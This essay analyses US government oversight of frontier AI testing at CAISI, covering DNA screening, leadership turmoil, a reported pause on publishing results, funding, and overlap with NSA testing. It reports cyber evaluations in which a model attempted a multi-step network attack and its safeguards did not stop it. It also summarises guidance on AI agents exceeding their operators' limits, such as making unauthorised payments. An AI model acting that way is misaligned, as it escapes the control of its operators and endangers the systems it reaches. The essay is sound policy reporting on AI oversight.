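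The word "demonstrable" could matter most in the long run. Biden's memorandum told AISI to test for autonomous malicious behavior and for models that automate the development of other dangerous models. The current mandate names neither. Its examples follow the words "such as", so it does not forbid these tests, but a cautious manager could read it as a reason to leave them out. When George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked in January about AI that improves itself, Kratsios suggested funding research and warned against regulating "hypothetical harms". But testing a model is not the same as regulating it, and evaluators usually have to look for a risk before anyone can demonstrate it.

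### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The AI work in which OSTP and NIST depended on each other most directly was about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers send sequences to companies, which make the DNA and ship it. Most orders are harmless, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus, and AI might help that person work out what to order or how to disguise it. Screening means comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and, if there is a match, checking the customer's identity and purpose.

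In Executive Order 14110, Biden divided the job between OSTP and NIST. OSTP's director had 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen. NIST was to work with industry on the technical side, including specifications for effective screening, good practice for managing databases of dangerous sequences, and ways to check that suppliers do what they promise. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

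OSTP, NIST and the funding agencies each needed the others. OSTP does not fund biology laboratories and cannot fine DNA companies, and NIST cannot regulate those companies. The funding agencies have leverage over laboratories, but each might have set different rules without a common framework. Without NIST's technical work, two companies could both say they screen while one missed sequences the other caught.

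OSTP published the framework on April 29, 2024, roughly on time. Suppliers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and to lower the threshold to 50 by October 2026. The lower threshold matters because a customer can order short pieces and join them later. NIST worked on the standards with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit partnership of universities and companies. Starting April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

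By then Trump had revoked the order behind the framework but left the framework in place. On May 5, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, he signed a separate order on biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He kept the central idea that federal research money should go only to suppliers that screen. In the Action Plan that July, his advisers went further than Biden had, calling for enforcement in place of suppliers' own assurances and for a way to share information about suspicious customers.

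OSTP missed the early August 2025 deadline, and the revision was still overdue at the end of the year. Laboratories and suppliers were left with a framework that the government had promised to change. The two presidents largely agreed on the need for screening, but the new administration had inherited an unfinished project and wanted its own version, which caused the delay. NIST could not fill the gap because no one was obliged to use its specifications, however good they were.

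### Testing under mandates that a president can revoke

The DNA framework gives some support to the usual objection that the next president can revoke a presidential mandate. Supporters of White House direction can reply that model testing continued despite a change of party, the end of Biden's order and both renamings, which is a good answer to anyone who predicted in early 2025 that the center would close.

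The case for White House direction is weaker as a defense of executive orders. The compulsory part of Biden's system, the reporting duty, ended with his order. Testing continued because the companies had agreed to it voluntarily and because Trump's officials decided they wanted it too. Obernolte, who generally supports the administration's AI policy, told Kratsios in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency for a long-term job.

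The tests can also continue while outsiders learn less about them. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He addressed it to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rather than to Lutnick. Publication did not stop altogether, since NIST's CAISI page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released ten days before the letter.

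## Has closer White House control helped or harmed the center?

Budd wrote about the halt to reports, one of several ways the White House became more involved with the center in 2026. White House officials also reportedly removed its new leader, took part in managing the center and gave security agencies some work it might have done. The administration has confirmed little of this, and most accounts rely on unnamed officials, so it is less clear who made these decisions than what happened.

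### Who is in charge

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but it replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a Commerce spokesman naming Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, as Burns's replacement. Mitchell's unnamed sources said Commerce changed its mind while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in, partly out of dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce could have announced a decision that the White House made.

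At about the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage the center. The claim comes from one senior Commerce official, who spoke to The Information six months later, according to Reuters. If the official is right, the White House gained influence over the center partly at Commerce's request. But the story also suits Commerce, because it makes Lutnick look cooperative at a time when the White House was complaining about his department.

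Fall resigned in July after three months as the center's director (Stanciuc, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick about the departure in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director of the center. The administration had not announced a permanent director by early December.

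Under the reported October plan, three senior CAISSI officials, whom The Information did not name, would move to the White House and answer to both men. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. No later account had clarified this by early December.

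An informal arrangement leaves Raman and Lutnick officially in charge. Suppose the center's biology testers find a serious flaw in a new model and want to tell its developer at once, but Cairncross wants to wait. If the team's head now also answers to Cairncross, he or she has to guess whose wishes count, and nobody outside would know about the disagreement.

OSTP's part is poorly documented. Kratsios appears in accounts of the reported invitation and the October plan, but both rely on anonymous officials and neither describes a decision he has made about the center. Other people have since gained authority over AI policy. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar and head of the Super Intelligence Force. According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the Force will coordinate the government's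 engagement with AI companies, among others. That overlaps with the mandate of the center, which NIST calls industry's primary contact for testing. The Force has no statutory authority, and Kratsios is not one of the four officials Trump chose to lead it (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The three CAISSI officials might therefore move to the White House and still not work closely with the people making the decisions.

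Supporters say closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could change or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Neither the benefits nor the interference has clearly happened yet, but turnover has harmed the center, whatever the reasons for each departure. It had two leaders in four months and then a part-time one. A written agreement saying who supervises the three officials and who approves their reports would answer most of the open questions about control. A permanent director who disagreed with the White House and kept the job would also answer most of them.

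### Whether the center stopped publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI security. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Cairncross was one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

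By November the AP was reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad. NIST lists several releases from after the reported pause:

- the assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on July 17
- a joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on July 23
- an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on September 17
- guidance in October on what to do when AI agents act outside their instructions
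- a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, open for comment until February 22, 2027

The model assessments have real technical content. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

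The list has no new report devoted to an American model, but its most recent pre-deployment evaluation of one dates from late 2024, about 18 months before the pause. The June instruction may have blocked reports the center was about to publish, or it may only have confirmed that not publishing such reports had become normal.

CAISI still publishes some results for American models as comparisons. The full version of its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for three American models on two hacking tests. In the first, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and builds the most powerful attack it can. The second is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

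| Model | Building attacks on browser software (% of possible points) | Hacking puzzles (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

A company choosing software can learn from the report that the American models are better at hacking. It learns much less about those models' remaining weaknesses, because the report is about GLM-5.2.

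The two letters from Congress contain different requests. In the June letter on his office's website, Senator Budd argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and steers American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room for some secrecy. Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, work that Trump's own AI Action Plan had assigned to it. The published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support his complaint. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. Lack of time might explain the Kimi K3 report's narrow scope, since it came out a week after the model did, but the center spent about three weeks on GLM-5.2. Under the plan,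 however, the center is to publish such work only "as appropriate".

Security concerns could reasonably explain why the center reports on Chinese models and not American ones. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and look for its flaws, so a public warning gives attackers little they couldn't find themselves. A report on an American model might show attackers how to get past its safeguards before the developer has fixed them. Reporting only on Chinese models also spares American companies embarrassment, and buyers get government warnings about only one country's products.

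If security is the reason for the pause, the center should be able to publish a report on an American model a few months late, with the dangerous details removed. If reports stay secret long after the developer has fixed the flaws, the critics will have the better explanation. The text of the June instruction would also help settle the question, especially if it shows whether the pause covers all models and when it ends.

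### Money and influence

The center is small. The AP puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for technology projects. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

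Congress sets the center's appropriation, so White House control did not by itself create this gap. But that control has not visibly narrowed the gap either, even though Kratsios told Congress in July that the center would benefit from more resources. The president's next budget request will be better evidence than that testimony of whether the White House supports more funding.

Influence is harder to measure. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities, but that the tests had little effect on the decision. The center also had only a marginal role in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

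Lutnick, who is two levels above the center, signed the letter that imposed the controls. If the decision had been his, the center would not have needed people in the White House to reach him. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. By that account, the center was too far from the decision, which is the White House's stated reason for moving the center's officials.

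Kratsios, however, does not appear in either account of who mattered in June. Axios lists Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the people running AI policy, and says Cairncross was in a dispute with Bessent. Reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross would therefore not necessarily have given the center more say. If Lutnick did invite both men to co-manage the center in April, the arrangement had done little for its influence by June.

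Britain offers better evidence that closeness to political leaders can help. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that, in documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. Some of CAISI's findings may be confidential, however, and the UK institute has far more people to do the testing, so political access may not explain the difference. But Britain does show that a testing body can be close to the head of government without companies refusing to work with it.

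The clearest sign of the center's influence would be a test that changed a decision. For instance, the center might find that a new model gives a beginner dangerous help with a virus, and the company might then delay the release until it had fixed the problem. This may already have happened in private. But until the government or the companies describe such cases, outsiders will judge the center by what happened in June, when it had done tests but more senior people decided on other grounds.

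### Whether security agencies should do the testing

A test of whether a model can hack into a bank must use realistic attacks, and if the model succeeds, the results may be dangerous to publish. Security agencies are used to keeping secrets, and their classified knowledge of how foreign hackers operate helps them judge which abilities matter. Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) has expertise the government needs for this testing.

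Trump gave security agencies a large role in testing AI models when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company might learn that its model is covered without seeing the tests behind that decision. NIST has only a consulting role in the tests, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

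Treasury's second job is to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes, as described in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Treasury is an unusual choice, but Bessent had been worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. The coordination problems therefore extended beyond the White House and Commerce.

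People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Those officials were partly right, but the center was never the only agency responsible for testing AI. Biden had already given the NSA the lead on classified cyber testing in 2024, and the center's current mandate covers unclassified evaluations. The order's tests concern hacking, so they don't replace the center's work on biological and chemical weapons. The larger change is that three other agencies now decide which models count as covered.

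Developers can choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before wider release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Later that month, though, Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic amounted to a licensing regime, according to Axios, so companies had reason to wonder how voluntary the arrangement would be. The White House finished the detailed framework for testing in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Reuters reported that the center has a role in the framework, but it is unclear how large that role is and whether a company should take a new model to the center or the NSA first.

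The center's strongest claim to this work is its relationship with the companies. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release and do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms. Later that month, Commerce removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal.

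Deleting the web page did not in itself end any agreement, and two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. The GLM-5.2 report supports their account. For its tests of ability, the center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI had evidently been willing to give the center unusual access. The completed report is dated July 8, more than a month after Trump signed the order.

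The center and the security agencies can also work together in public. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice for organizations that train or test AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, such as contacting an outside party or making a payment without permission. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop them quickly. It also recommends that companies notify the government of incidents and share information publicly. Much of the text builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, so the center and its parent agency clearly contributed to the content.

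General advice is much easier to publish than test results, and the October document does not settle who should do the testing. But it weakens the idea that the government must choose between the center and the NSA. Both could test the same model and compare their results, which would be a useful check. If the NSA's classified tests regularly caught dangerous abilities that the center had missed, there would be a strong case for having the agency lead on hacking tests. If the results mostly agreed, the government would gain little from keeping them all secret. Publishing the August framework would at least show which of the two has the final word when they disagree.
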